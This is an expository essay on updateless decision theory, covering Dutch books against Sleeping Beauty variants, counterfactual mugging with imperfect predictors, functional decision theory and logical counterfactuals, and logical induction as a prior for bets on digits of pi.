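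The credence is 0.9 because 18 copies see green in one case and only 2 in the other. But the 18 copies make one trade between them, and the prior calculation counts it once. By applying 0.9 to the whole trade, each copy in effect counts the $12 gain 18 times and the $52 loss only twice. Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that a copy might correct for this by taking only its share of responsibility, which is 1/18 of the gain or 1/2 of the loss:

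0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −$2

This makes the copy refuse, as the agent wanted before the experiment.

Yudkowsky concluded that agents would not want their future selves to update on anthropic evidence, which is evidence about one's own existence or location. A reader replied with a version without copies. Twenty people can agree on a strategy before they draw all the marbles from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red or 2 green and 18 red. Everyone who draws a green marble votes on the same trade. Each voter should be 90% confident that the bucket was mostly green, yet the group should agree in advance to refuse the trade. Yudkowsky thought this was an extremely good point. It suggests that the difficulty comes from how the copies use the credence of 0.9, not from their being copies.

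Changing who gets to decide confirms this. If the experimenter picks one of the twenty people before the draw and asks only that person, and only if they draw green, saying yes is worth

½ × 0.9 × 12 − ½ × 0.1 × 52 = +$2.80

and the updated calculation gives the right answer. But if the experimenter picks one person from those who drew green, each green-drawer's chance of being the one picked is 1/18 or 1/2, depending on the bucket. Someone who takes this into account returns to even odds and refuses, just as the players with hats return to 3/4. The person's evidence about the bucket from a green marble is the same in both versions, but the number of deciders it represents is not.

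### Which Beauties lose money for certain

Sleeping Beauty's price of 2/3 came from comparing policies. An updateful Beauty has to derive it from her credence on waking, and whether she succeeds depends on whether she counts her other purchases. She counts only the ticket in front of her if she follows causal decision theory, but also counts the one she would buy at any other awakening if she follows evidential decision theory.

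Christopher Hitchcock (2004) devised a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday the bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for $15 that pays $30 on tails. At each awakening, the bookmaker sells her a ticket for $10 that pays $20 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 on the first ticket and gains $10 on the second, for a net loss of $5. If it lands tails, she gains $15 and then loses $10 twice, which is also a net loss of $5.

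A causal halfer accepts all of these bets, at least if the bookmaker adds a tiny discount to break her indifference. An evidential halfer refuses the second ticket because she would gain $10 if the coin landed heads but lose $20 over two days if it landed tails, an expected loss of $5. Hitchcock's Dutch book therefore works only against causal halfers.

The philosopher R. A. Briggs (2010) proved a more general result, which Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, summarises. Let P(w) be the halfer's credence in world w, N(w) the number of awakenings there, and X(w) what the bet pays at each awakening, net of its cost. The evidential halfer expects to take the bet N(w) times in w, so she gives that world the weight P(w)N(w)X(w). The causal thirder counts only a single payoff of X(w), but her credence in w is proportional to P(w)N(w).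 Both therefore accept a bet when

Σ P(w)N(w)X(w) > 0

An updateless agent accepts under the same condition. Briggs proved that Beauties who bet this way are immune to Dutch books. For bets like Hitchcock's, this is because each bet Beauty accepts has a positive expected total under the prior, counting all the times she takes it. The whole set of bets then has a positive expected total too, so it can't lose money in every world.

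The four combinations set these prices for the ticket on tails:

| Credence in heads on waking | Decision theory | Betting price for tails | Open to a Dutch book? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Causal | 1/2 | Yes |
| 1/2 | Evidential | 2/3 | No |
| 1/3 | Causal | 2/3 | No |
| 1/3 | Evidential | 4/5 | Yes |

The evidential thirder counts the second awakening twice, once in her credence and once in the number of tickets. Bovens and Rabinowicz give a Dutch book against her. On Sunday she buys a ticket for $30 that pays $60 on heads. At each awakening she sells, for $10, a ticket that pays $50 on heads. She considers this sale fair because she expects to lose $40 with probability 1/3 and to gain $20 over two days with probability 2/3. If the coin lands heads, she gains $30 on the Sunday ticket and loses $40 on the sale, and if it lands tails, she loses $30 on the Sunday ticket and gains $20 on the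 two sales, so she loses $10 either way.

Briggs's result assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening. Conitzer drops this assumption and constructs a Dutch book that works against evidential decision theorists, whether they are halfers or thirders. Beauty now wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again without remembering the earlier awakening. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. When she wakes in a white room, three of the four possible outcomes remain. Each includes exactly one white awakening, so halfers and thirders alike should give each a credence of 1/3. In two of the three, Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's.

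The bookmaker offers two bets:

- **Bet 1**, before the experiment, costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin shows "grey".
- **Bet 2**, at every awakening in a white or black room, costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin shows "opposite".

| | Second coin shows "grey" | Second coin shows "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +22 | −20 |
| Bet 2 | −24 | +9 twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Every Beauty accepts bet 1, which has an expected gain of 1. In a white room, an evidential Beauty treats accepting bet 2 as strong evidence that she would also accept it in a black room, since nothing in the problem distinguishes the two colours. She expects to gain 18 with probability 2/3 and lose 24 with probability 1/3, for an expected gain of 4, so she accepts. She accepts in a black room for the same reason. A causal Beauty expects a payout of 2/3 × 33 = 22 for a price of 24, so she refuses and avoids the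 loss.

Under the prior, always accepting bet 2 is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. The evidential Beauty gets a positive number because seeing a white room rules out the case where Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, which is the only case where accepting in a black room loses her money. She still counts the gains from accepting in black rooms when the second coin shows "opposite". An updateless Beauty can use the same link between her choices in white and black rooms without accepting the bet, because she still counts the case where she loses.

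An evidential Beauty could escape by denying that her choice in one room tells her anything about her choice in the other. Conitzer finds this implausible, because if we see someone treat a person on their left kindly, we expect them to be kind to people on their right too, unless we know of a relevant difference between the two sides. The same bets also work without amnesia, against two Beauties who are psychological twins with a joint account, one waking in the white room and the other in the black.

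### Whether the bets can settle the credence

Armstrong argues that even if Beauty should pay 2/3 for a ticket on tails, this does not show that her credence in tails should be 2/3. An evidential halfer and a causal thirder pay the same price, which depends on whether Beauty adds or averages the gains of her awakened selves. Dutch books like Hitchcock's work only if she treats the losses on different days as her own combined loss. Long-run frequencies do not help much, because heads comes up in half of the experiments but at only a third of the awakenings. Armstrong concludes that ordinary probability is unsuited to these problems, and that Beauty can decide what to do without a credence about which awakening she is in.

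The bets do not settle Beauty's credence in heads, but other evidence or arguments might. Elga's argument for 1/3, for instance, does not mention bets. Ackermans (2024) also argues without them in *Sleeping Beauty*, by supposing that Beauty has a lucid dream on each day. While dreaming, she does not know what day it is or how the coin landed. She should give heads a credence of 1/2, since she knows the coin is fair, and she has no reason to think one day more likely than the other, so the four combinations of coin and day are equally likely. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out heads on Tuesday, and conditionalizing on this gives heads a credence of 1/3.

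A halfer could object that a Beauty who dreams on both days has evidence on waking that the original Beauty lacks. The original Beauty has no earlier moment that day when she is unsure whether she will wake. The dream argument therefore depends on her credence being the same with and without the dreams. *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026) develops the argument against followers of the philosopher David Lewis, using only principles of rationality that they accept. It first shows that waking from the dream lowers Beauty's credence in heads below 1/2, then uses two further assumptions about her credences while dreaming to reach 1/3.

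Halfers can also separate credence from betting. Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb (2006) defended a credence of 1/2 in heads together with a betting price of 1/3 for heads, equivalent to 2/3 for tails. They compared Beauty to someone who knows that a bookmaker's bet will use real money if a coin lands tails and forged notes if it lands heads. That person should refuse an even-money bet on heads, even though their credence in heads is 1/2. Bovens and Rabinowicz reply that the comparison fails because every offer Beauty receives is real, however the coin landed. Only the number of offers differs, and they argue that this gives a causal decision theorist no reason to bet at odds that differ from her credence. They regard the choice between a causal thirder and an evidential halfer as something of a stalemate, though they prefer the causal thirder.

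Some defenders of updating reject the demand that credences should be chosen to fit a decision theory. The post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* disagrees with Bradley and Leitgeb about the gap between credences and odds, and argues that being open to a Dutch book does not show that Beauty is irrational, at least if she is a halfer. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues more broadly that rules for updating on one's own existence have their own epistemic justification. The post allows that such rules might fail on epistemic grounds, but treats that as a separate objection from the complaint that they work badly with evidential decision theory (EDT).

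This reply creates a problem for an updateful evidential agent. If the evidence supports a credence of 1/3 in heads, she must either price the tails ticket at 4/5, which lets a bookmaker exploit her, or change how she turns credences into choices. An updateless agent does not face this choice, because it can believe whatever the evidence supports when it wakes and still pay 2/3 for the ticket.

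## What ties a decision in one world to a decision in another

The price formula has a term K for what a policy changes in worlds where the agent never gets the offer. K was easy to calculate in the mugging because Omega predicts perfectly. But most predictors make mistakes, and most copies are inexact. K then depends on how much the decision in one world determines what happens in another, and decision theorists disagree about how to calculate that.

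### A predictor that is sometimes wrong

Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability q, whether the agent would pay or refuse. After tails, a payer gets $100 with probability q. A refuser gets $100 with probability 1 − q, because Omega sometimes mistakes it for a payer. The policy of paying therefore adds 100q − 100(1 − q) = 100(2q − 1) dollars to what the agent can expect after tails. Tails has a prior probability of ½, so K is 50(2q − 1). Dividing by P(o), which is also ½, gives

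betting price = 100(2q − 1)

| Omega's accuracy q | Most the agent should pay after heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | $100 |
| 0.75 | $50 |
| 0.55 | $10 |
| 0.5 | $0 |
| 0.4 | −$20 |

An Omega with 0.5 accuracy is guessing, so the agent gains nothing by paying. At 0.4 accuracy, Omega rewards refusers more often than payers, and the agent would need a $20 subsidy to adopt a policy of paying.

Omega's overall accuracy can be a misleading guide to how much an agent should pay. Let *a* be the probability that Omega predicts payment if the agent would pay, and *b* the probability that it predicts payment if the agent would refuse. The most the agent should pay is then 100(*a* − *b*). Suppose 95% of people pay, and Omega predicts payment for everyone. It is right 95% of the time, but *a* and *b* are both 1, so nobody should pay it anything.

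The same difference matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Let *a* now be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and *b* the probability that they cooperate if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2*a* and defecting is worth 3*b* + (1 − *b*) = 1 + 2*b*, so the agent should cooperate if *a* − *b* is more than ½. The difference is 1 against an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with a player who is certain to make the same choice as the agent 90% of the time, which makes the difference 0.8.

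All of this relies on the word "if" in the definitions of *a* and *b*. If the agent is a fixed program, it has only one answer to Omega's request, and that answer is a mathematical fact. To find both *a* and *b*, we have to ask what Omega would predict if the program gave an answer that it does not give. This is a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would be true if a mathematical fact were different. Decision theorists have tried to make sense of such claims with proofs, causal graphs and conditional probabilities.

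### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a version of UDT that chooses by proving theorems. Let A() be the agent's program and E() a program for its whole environment, including any copies of the agent. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o it goes through the actions, and looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that

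A() = a → E() = o

It returns the first action for which such a proof exists.

In the mugging, let E() calculate the agent's expected value under the prior, and suppose Omega predicts by running A(). The possible values are $45 and $0, so the search starts with $45. It finds a proof that paying leads to $45 and returns "pay". The procedure does not need the location of Omega's copy of the agent as an input, because a proof about E() has to account for that copy anyway.

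The main defect arises because, in logic, a false statement implies every statement. For example, suppose a program always outputs "Low" in an environment where High leads to an outcome of 3, Med to 2 and Low to 1. Peano arithmetic proves that this program does not output "Med". It therefore proves that if the program outputs "Med", the outcome is 3. If the search tries Med before High, it reports that Med is the program's best action.

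The defect does less damage when the procedure evaluates itself. Suppose Peano arithmetic could prove that the procedure does not choose some action. It could then also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, so the search would have to return either that action, which would contradict the first proof, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. In the second case the agent gets the best outcome. If no such proof about its choices exists, false antecedents cause no trouble. Soares and Fallenstein are still troubled that the procedure can misjudge the options of other programs.

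Even without false antecedents, the procedure is impractical because it requires knowing whether a proof exists, however long the search would take. It also has no natural way to represent partial correlation. A proof establishes that an outcome follows, but if Omega is right three times in four for reasons the agent cannot write down as a program, there may be nothing to prove. A provably good reply can also lead to a poor result. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives that many dollars if the total is at most 10. The human writes 9, expecting the agent to predict it. The agent does, and writes 1 because any higher number would get it nothing.

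### Setting the output of a shared algorithm

A different approach starts from the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which an arrow from one event to another means that the second depends on the first. To evaluate an action, a causal decision theorist removes all the arrows that lead into it, sets the action directly, and recalculates its effects, an operation Pearl writes as *do*. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the agent's choice does not cause the copy's, so the probability p that the copy cooperates stays fixed. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the causal agent defects.

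Choosing policies does not remove this problem, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a case of blackmail. An honest researcher has stolen the original code of a trading program. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the program $150 million each unless the program pays $100 million, but will do so only if confident that the program will pay. Before the researcher decides, the program has a chance to rewrite itself to refuse. If the program would take this chance, the researcher could deduce that from the original code and would leave the program alone. But a causal agent regards the stolen copy as separate from its present choice. If it is sure that the virus is coming, it sees the rewrite only as a way to lose $150 million instead of $100 million, and it might pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten. A causal agent that chooses policies also gives in to this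 blackmail. Likewise, if Omega made its prediction from an old copy of the agent's program, the causal calculation sets K to 0.

The remedy is to add logical facts to the graph. The output of the agent's algorithm gets its own node, with arrows to every place where something runs the algorithm. The agent then intervenes on this node instead of on its physical action. In the notation used earlier for UDT 1.1,

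π = argmaxᵨ E[ u | do(π = ρ) ]

In the mugging, one arrow runs from this node to the agent's reply after heads and another to Omega's prediction after tails. Setting the output to "pay" changes both. If Omega is right with probability q, a second node represents its random errors, so *a* is q and *b* is 1 − q. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends a theory of this kind, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent considers which output of its decision function would have the best results. The paper uses the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between the function and whatever depends on its output.

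The main defect of using a graph is that someone has to draw it. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. Finding every exact copy would not be enough. If an opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite, the graph needs an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's and a source of randomness. Other programs may be correlated with the agent's without referring to it, and nobody has a general rule for how their outputs would change if the agent's decision did.

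A LessWrong post, *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues that this makes interventionist agents defect against one another in practice. Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and two agents are unlikely to do so in exactly the same way. Their approximations are then separate nodes, both downstream of the ideal theory but neither downstream of the other. An agent that sets its own output therefore leaves the other player's fixed, and so it defects.

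Conditioning on the agent's choice can give a different result from intervening on it. Suppose that each player's program gives the ideal theory's answer with probability 0.9, and that their errors are independent. The agent thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting. If it learns that its own program cooperates, the probability that the other program does too is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it learns that its program defects, that probability is 0.18. Conditioning therefore gives a difference *a* − *b* of 0.64, which is enough for cooperation. Under intervention, both probabilities are 0.5 and the difference is 0.

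An interventionist could reply that the two programs might be the same. If the agent gives this a probability of *s*, then *a* − *b* is *s*, so it cooperates only if *s* is above 50%. According to the post, such confidence is unjustified, because even the slightest difference between the programs makes them separate nodes. Another reply is that both players may follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems, even if they approximate it in hard ones. But they would then have to classify problems as simple or hard in exactly the same way.

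The post also considers agents that each imagine they are running the ideal theory, which would mean that each one's decision influences the other player's. Each would then expect the other to cooperate because it imagines the same thing, and would see a chance to defect without being caught, so both would defect.

A commenter objected that the post takes the rules for logical nodes too seriously, since a graph is a practical model that different agents may draw differently. That seems right to me, and it would allow an agent to give two near-copies a single node if that predicted their behaviour well. But then how much the agent will pay depends on a modelling choice that the theory doesn't settle. The agent may pay up to $100 if it gives Omega's rough copy of its program the same node as itself, but it will pay nothing if it gives the copy an unconnected node.

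*dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* proposes keeping only the correlations that would survive a change to the agent's source code. Suppose two Omegas are each right 75% of the time. One runs a rough copy of the agent's program. The other has never seen the program and predicts from the agent's school reports, because conscientious pupils tend to pay when they grow up. Changing the program would have changed the rough copy but not the school reports, so the agent should pay the first Omega up to $50 and the second nothing. The test is less helpful with twins. Changing one twin's code leaves the other running the old code unless the change applies to both, and we can't tell whether it does without first deciding whether they share an algorithm.

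Some philosophers question why the agent should suppose anything impossible. Wolfgang Schwarz suggests replacing the mathematical falsehood with "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", an ordinary claim that could have been true. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* develops this idea by arguing that "my algorithm" can refer to different functions in different possible worlds, just as "the winner" can refer to different people. If I had run another algorithm, my algorithm would have had another output, with no change to mathematics. The supposition is impossible only if the agent is certain which function it runs and holds this fixed while imagining a different output. Few people are in that position, but a program that can read its own code might be.

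Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable even for such a program. Philosophers have already proposed accounts that use impossible worlds, add mathematical facts to causal models, or reinterpret the words in the supposition. One worry about all of them is that they may violate the axioms of probability, since if a contradiction is certain, a statement and its negation are both certain. Kocurek answers this by distinguishing what "not" means to the agent who entertains the supposition from what it means in the axioms. He accepts that context has to determine which reinterpretations are reasonable.

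Avoiding the contradiction does not by itself give us K. If the agent had run a different algorithm, an Omega that copied its program would have had a different copy. It is still unclear whether a near-copy built by someone else would have been different too.

### Treating the choice as evidence

The UDT 1.1 formula of Demski and colleagues conditions on the agent's policy, with π = ρ where the interventionist formula has do(π = ρ), and it doesn't use proofs. The agent asks how good it would expect things to be, under its prior, on learning that its policy is ρ. This handles near-copies easily because the agent needs only a correlation, not a shared node. It also handles imperfect predictors, where *a* and *b* are the conditional probabilities that Omega predicts payment. To use the formula, the agent needs a prior over the outputs of its own program and of others like it, which are mathematical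 facts.

One defect is that an agent certain it will refuse Omega can't evaluate paying, because its policy of paying has probability 0 and an expectation conditional on an event of probability 0 is undefined. Adding a little uncertainty fixes this but can create another problem. Following an example from Soares and Fallenstein, suppose the agent is almost certain that it will refuse, and believes it would pay only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Conditional on paying, it expects $45 from the mugging and a $200 repair bill, so it refuses. Its belief that it would refuse was accurate only because it held that belief. Some accounts also leave the agent open to exploitation by a bookmaker who sells it bets on its own choice.

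The other common complaint is that conditioning counts correlations that give the agent no control. David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news", and Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a second blackmail case. A trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program perfectly. The researcher sends the program a message asking for $100 million in two cases: if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse. The message explains this rule. An updateful evidential agent that reads the message infers that if it pays, there is no scandal, so it pays $100 million rather than lose $150 million.

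However, an updateless agent that conditions on its policy should refuse. Assuming that its policy is not evidence about the scandal before any message arrives, the expected losses in millions of dollars are:

| Policy | No scandal (0.996) | Scandal (0.004) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on getting the message | 100 | 150 | 100.2 |
| Refuse on getting the message | 0 | 150 | 0.6 |

The program loses its $100 million by updating on the message, so this case does not count against conditioning as such.

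A harder case is the Smoking Lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a brain lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. An evidential agent avoids smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Ellery Eells argued in 1984 that agents with enough self-knowledge can usually escape this reasoning. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, an agent that already knows it has the desire learns nothing more about the lesion from its choice. An updateless agent can treat the desire as an observation and adopt the policy of smoking if it observes the desire. Adopting this policy is not evidence of the lesion if the lesion affects only the desire.

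That defence fails if the lesion affects how the agent chooses its policy. This is true of the Omega that predicts from school reports, because whatever made the agent a conscientious pupil also shaped how it now makes decisions. An agent that conditions will pay this Omega up to $50, just as it would pay the one with a copy of its program. I find that price hard to defend when Omega's prediction doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. But an agent that refuses to pay for that reason also has to defect against a near-copy whose program someone else wrote, because in both cases the correlation comes from a common cause and the agent's choice has no effect on what the other party does.

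Conditioning does not guarantee cooperation with near-copies either. In the earlier example, suppose the agent has worked out that the ideal theory recommends cooperating. The other player then cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever the agent's own program does, so *a* − *b* is 0 and the agent should defect. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* allows for this by requiring that nothing the agent knows makes its choice uninformative about the other player's. It also recommends conditioning over intervention only to those who want an updateless agent to cooperate reliably with similar opponents. There is no neutral measure by which one of the two is correct.

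### Agreeing about the coin but not about Omega

Suppose Ann and Ben both know that the coin is fair and that it landed heads. Ann thinks Omega is right with probability 0.75, and Ben thinks 0.55. Ann will pay up to $50 and Ben up to $10. If Omega asks for $30, the policy of paying is worth ½ × 50 − ½ × 30 = $10 by Ann's estimate and ½ × 10 − ½ × 30 = −$10 by Ben's. They have the same credences about the coin before and after the toss, so their different prices don't reflect a disagreement about the coin.

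With an ordinary Omega, they could look up its record, provided that the record covers both payers and refusers. Without a record, their disagreement may be about a logical counterfactual, which is hard to test. Ben refuses, so he may later learn how often Omega recognises him as a refuser, but he never learns what it would have predicted if his program had paid. In general, an agent takes only one of its options, so its estimates for the others go unchecked. Two agents could agree on every mathematical statement they can check and still disagree about what would follow from an action that neither takes. The disagreement could persist even if it cost them both money, because neither would see a prediction fail.

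They might avoid the question by looking for a bet on which their estimates do not matter. If they have to decide on this bet together, they could average their estimates to 0.65, which gives a price of $30. They could also pool the reasons behind their estimates, such as which past cases each considers similar. That uses more information, but they then have to decide how much weight to give each reason.

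A better way is to test the methods that produced the estimates on questions that do have answers. Ann and Ben could apply Omega's prediction method to 200 programs short enough to run, and compare the predictions with the actual outputs. If Ann's method gives a probability of 0.75 that each prediction is correct, Ben's gives 0.55, and 150 turn out to be correct, then Ann's average Brier score is 0.1875 and Ben's is 0.2275. Lower scores are better, so they have a reason to use Ann's method for the agent too. In practice, each method would give different probabilities for different programs, and Ann and Ben could keep a running score.

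Ann and Ben could also combine their methods from the start and let the methods learn from everything either person has observed. This takes more computation, but it shows how well each method does alongside the others. A method that looks good among Ann's might add nothing once Ben's are available.

Both kinds of test assume, without any guarantee, that a method that works on short programs will also work on the agent. The agent may also learn too much, because a method that is good at predicting programs could reveal what Omega's program predicts about the agent. An agent that updates on this prediction will find *a* and *b* equal and have no reason to pay. To use the better estimate of q, it has to learn from other mathematical facts while still choosing its policy as if it did not know Omega's prediction.

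## Bets on mathematical facts

An agent can lose its reason to pay by learning Omega's prediction. If Omega replaces the coin with a logical coin, the agent can also lose that reason just by thinking, because it can work out how the coin landed.

Suppose Omega bases a bet on a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $100, provided Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $10 had the digit been even. When the agent first hears of the bet, it has not calculated the digit and has a credence of ½ in each parity. By the time Omega asks for the money, the agent has used a faster computer to check that the digit is even.

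If the agent can use its old credence of ½ as a prior, the arithmetic is the same as for a coin, so the policy of paying is worth $45 and the agent should pay up to $100. However, it is unclear whether the agent can use ½ as a prior.

### Why a digit is harder than a coin

An agent betting on a real coin can think for as long as it likes before choosing a policy, because thinking won't reveal how the coin landed. But thinking can reveal a digit of pi, so choosing a policy before the observation means choosing it before calculating the digit. The agent therefore has to choose its policy after doing some mathematics, but not too much.

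Ordinary probability theory does not supply a prior for that moment. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that the axioms require B to be at least as probable as A if A implies B. If the digit is even, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is even, since a true statement follows from anything. An agent that obeys the axioms must therefore be as sure of the digit's parity as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A credence of ½ breaks this rule, although it is natural for anyone who has not done the calculation.

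If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would do after confirming that the digit is even, but an agent that checked would find that it is odd. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post about this kind of mugging, argued that Omega's question is therefore undefined.

Nesov suggested in 2009 that Omega could edit the agent's program. If the program calculates the digit's parity and pays if the result is "even", Omega replaces the calculation with the result "even" and runs the rest. This works if the calculation is in one place. But a program might calculate the digit by several methods and stop if the results disagree, and Omega then has to decide how much to edit. Two agents that always behave alike in reality could get different payouts if Omega found every calculation in one program but missed some in the other.

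Another suggestion, from the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, is to compare the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, there are proofs both that the agent would pay if the digit were even and that it would refuse, because a false supposition implies everything. But one proof may only need to follow the agent's program, while the other has to calculate the digit and derive a contradiction. Omega goes by the shorter proof. If the digit is easy to calculate, however, the proof by contradiction is also short, and the agent can lose its reward even though its program says to pay.

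Omega can avoid both problems by estimating the probability that the agent will pay, conditional on the digit being even, before anyone can calculate the digit. If the digit turns out to be odd, Omega pays the $100 with that probability. It never has to suppose anything it knows to be false. If its estimates are accurate, the policy of paying is still worth $45 at the outset, so the game makes sense.

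### Should the agent pay?

The main argument in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* is about an AI that has to write a successor to play Omega's game, with the gains and losses going to the AI. The AI cannot calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether the successor pays when asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even. (The post's own stakes are $10,000 and $100.) With a credence of ½, the AI should accept the bet and write a successor that pays.

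An agent that would accept this bet but later refuse to pay is inconsistent over time, just as updateful agents are when the bet is on a coin. The post concludes that any agent willing to bet on digits of pi seems to need a fixed prior over mathematics and must keep paying even when the digit's parity has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Its author found this startling and asked whether there was a way out.

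An agent that sees a coin land heads learns only which possible world it is in, but an agent that calculates a digit learns that one of the worlds on its list was never possible. One commenter thought that this should change the value of the whole policy, so the agent should refuse to pay. The objection is especially strong if the prior measures how much the agent cares about each world. An agent can care about a world it does not inhabit, but here no such world exists. The agent that pays is $10 poorer in every consistent world, though whether such a loss is a sign of incoherence is a separate question.

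A defender of paying can reply that the rewards are often real. Suppose Omega plays the game once with each of 1,000 digits, about half of them even. An agent that always pays loses $10 about 500 times and gains $100 about 500 times, so it ends up roughly $45,000 ahead in the actual world. An agent that always refuses gets nothing. Similarly, if Omega chose the digit's position at random, it could have chosen a position with an odd digit, and the game is equivalent to one with a coin flip. The reply is weaker if there is only one digit and Omega was always going to use it. Then the payer would receive the $100 only in a logically impossible world, and the argument for paying has to rest entirely on what the agent would have agreed to before it knew the digit.

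That argument is limited too, because it commits the agent to paying only in bets on facts that it did not know when it chose its policy. Nobody would agree in advance to pay Omega if 2 + 2 = 4 in return for a reward if 2 + 2 = 5, because everyone already knows the answer. How often the agent should pay therefore depends on how much mathematics it had done when it chose its policy, and on its credences then in the statements it had not yet settled.

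### Prices for unproved sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a way to produce such credences, called logical induction, which treats them as prices in a market. Pₙ(φ) is the price on day n of a ticket on a mathematical sentence φ. A slow deductive process adds theorems to a list. For example, the list on day n might contain every sentence with a proof of at most n characters. If the prices are good, a provable sentence should have a high price before its proof appears.

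A trader is a rule for buying or selling tickets at today's prices, based on all the prices so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one ticket on it every day. Let t be the day on which the theorem is added to the list. Before then, the list doesn't rule out that the tickets are worthless, so the trader risks up to $0.50t. Afterwards, each ticket is worth $1, so the trader gains $0.50 every day and its total gain grows without limit.

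The general definition of this kind of profit uses, for each day n, every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that makes all the theorems on the list true and respects the rules for words like "and", "or" and "not". Each assignment gives a value for the trader's total holdings. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, where "efficiently computable" means that the time needed to work out the trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

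A trader can make money even from sentences that the list never settles. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten tickets on φ at $0.20 each and ten on ψ at $0.30 each, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" joins the list, every remaining assignment makes at least one of the two sentences true, so the tickets are worth at least $10. This has the same structure as a Dutch book, and Garrabrant and colleagues see their criterion as a weaker form of the classical requirement to avoid Dutch books. It excludes traders that need too much computation and allows losses that stay bounded.

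"Logical Induction" proves that a computable market can satisfy its criterion for any deductive process. Roughly, the algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, includes more of them each day, and finds prices at which this large trader has no reason to trade. For such prices to exist, each trader's orders must change continuously as prices change. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 0.50. A trader that bought it at every price below 0.50 and sold it at 0.50 or above would trade at every price. If the trader's orders instead changed continuously from buying to selling, there would be a price at which it did neither.

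If no efficient method can predict the late digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is 7" approaches 0.10 as n grows, because a trader could exploit any lasting departure from 0.10. Likewise, the price of "the nth digit is odd" approaches 0.50, which is the prior the agent needs for Omega's game. However, the guarantees apply only in the long run, and the criterion allows almost any prices on a given early day. Garrabrant and colleagues also warn that their algorithm may take a very long time to reach good prices and is not a method for making decisions.

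A logical inductor, meaning a market that satisfies the criterion, is updateful by design. Once someone has calculated the digit, the price of "odd" moves to 0 or 1, and an agent that uses the latest prices will not pay Omega. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a decision theory that tries to avoid this by having the agent stay unsure which mathematical axioms are true. The paper explains that this fails because being updateless about which theory is true is different from being updateless about computations. Uncertainty about the axioms can cover both an axiom and its negation, since each may describe a consistent world, but it need not leave any weight on a wrong digit of pi, which describes no consistent world.

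### Choosing early and calculating later

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes using the same market at two stages. Suppose the agent has time to run it until day n. It first runs the market to a much earlier day m, for example the logarithm of n, and uses the prices on that day to choose a policy. In this setting, a policy is a program that takes the prices on day n as input and returns an action. With simplified notation, the agent chooses

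π = argmaxₚ Eₘ[ U | π = p ]

where Eₘ is an expectation under the prices on day m. The agent then runs the market to day n and does what the policy prescribes. The later prices play the same role as an observation in UDT 1.1. Every so often the agent picks a policy at random instead, so that the market has evidence about what untried policies lead to.

In Omega's game, the agent will eventually learn to choose the policy of paying if the digit is too hard to calculate by day m. The method also helps against a predictor with less computing power than the agent. Suppose such a predictor puts $100 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave a $10 note lying beside the box. The agent can work out the prediction, and once it has, it loses nothing by taking the note, so an updateful agent takes it. The predictor expects this and leaves the box empty. An agent that chooses its policy before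 it can work out the prediction will choose to leave the note, and it finds $100 in the box.

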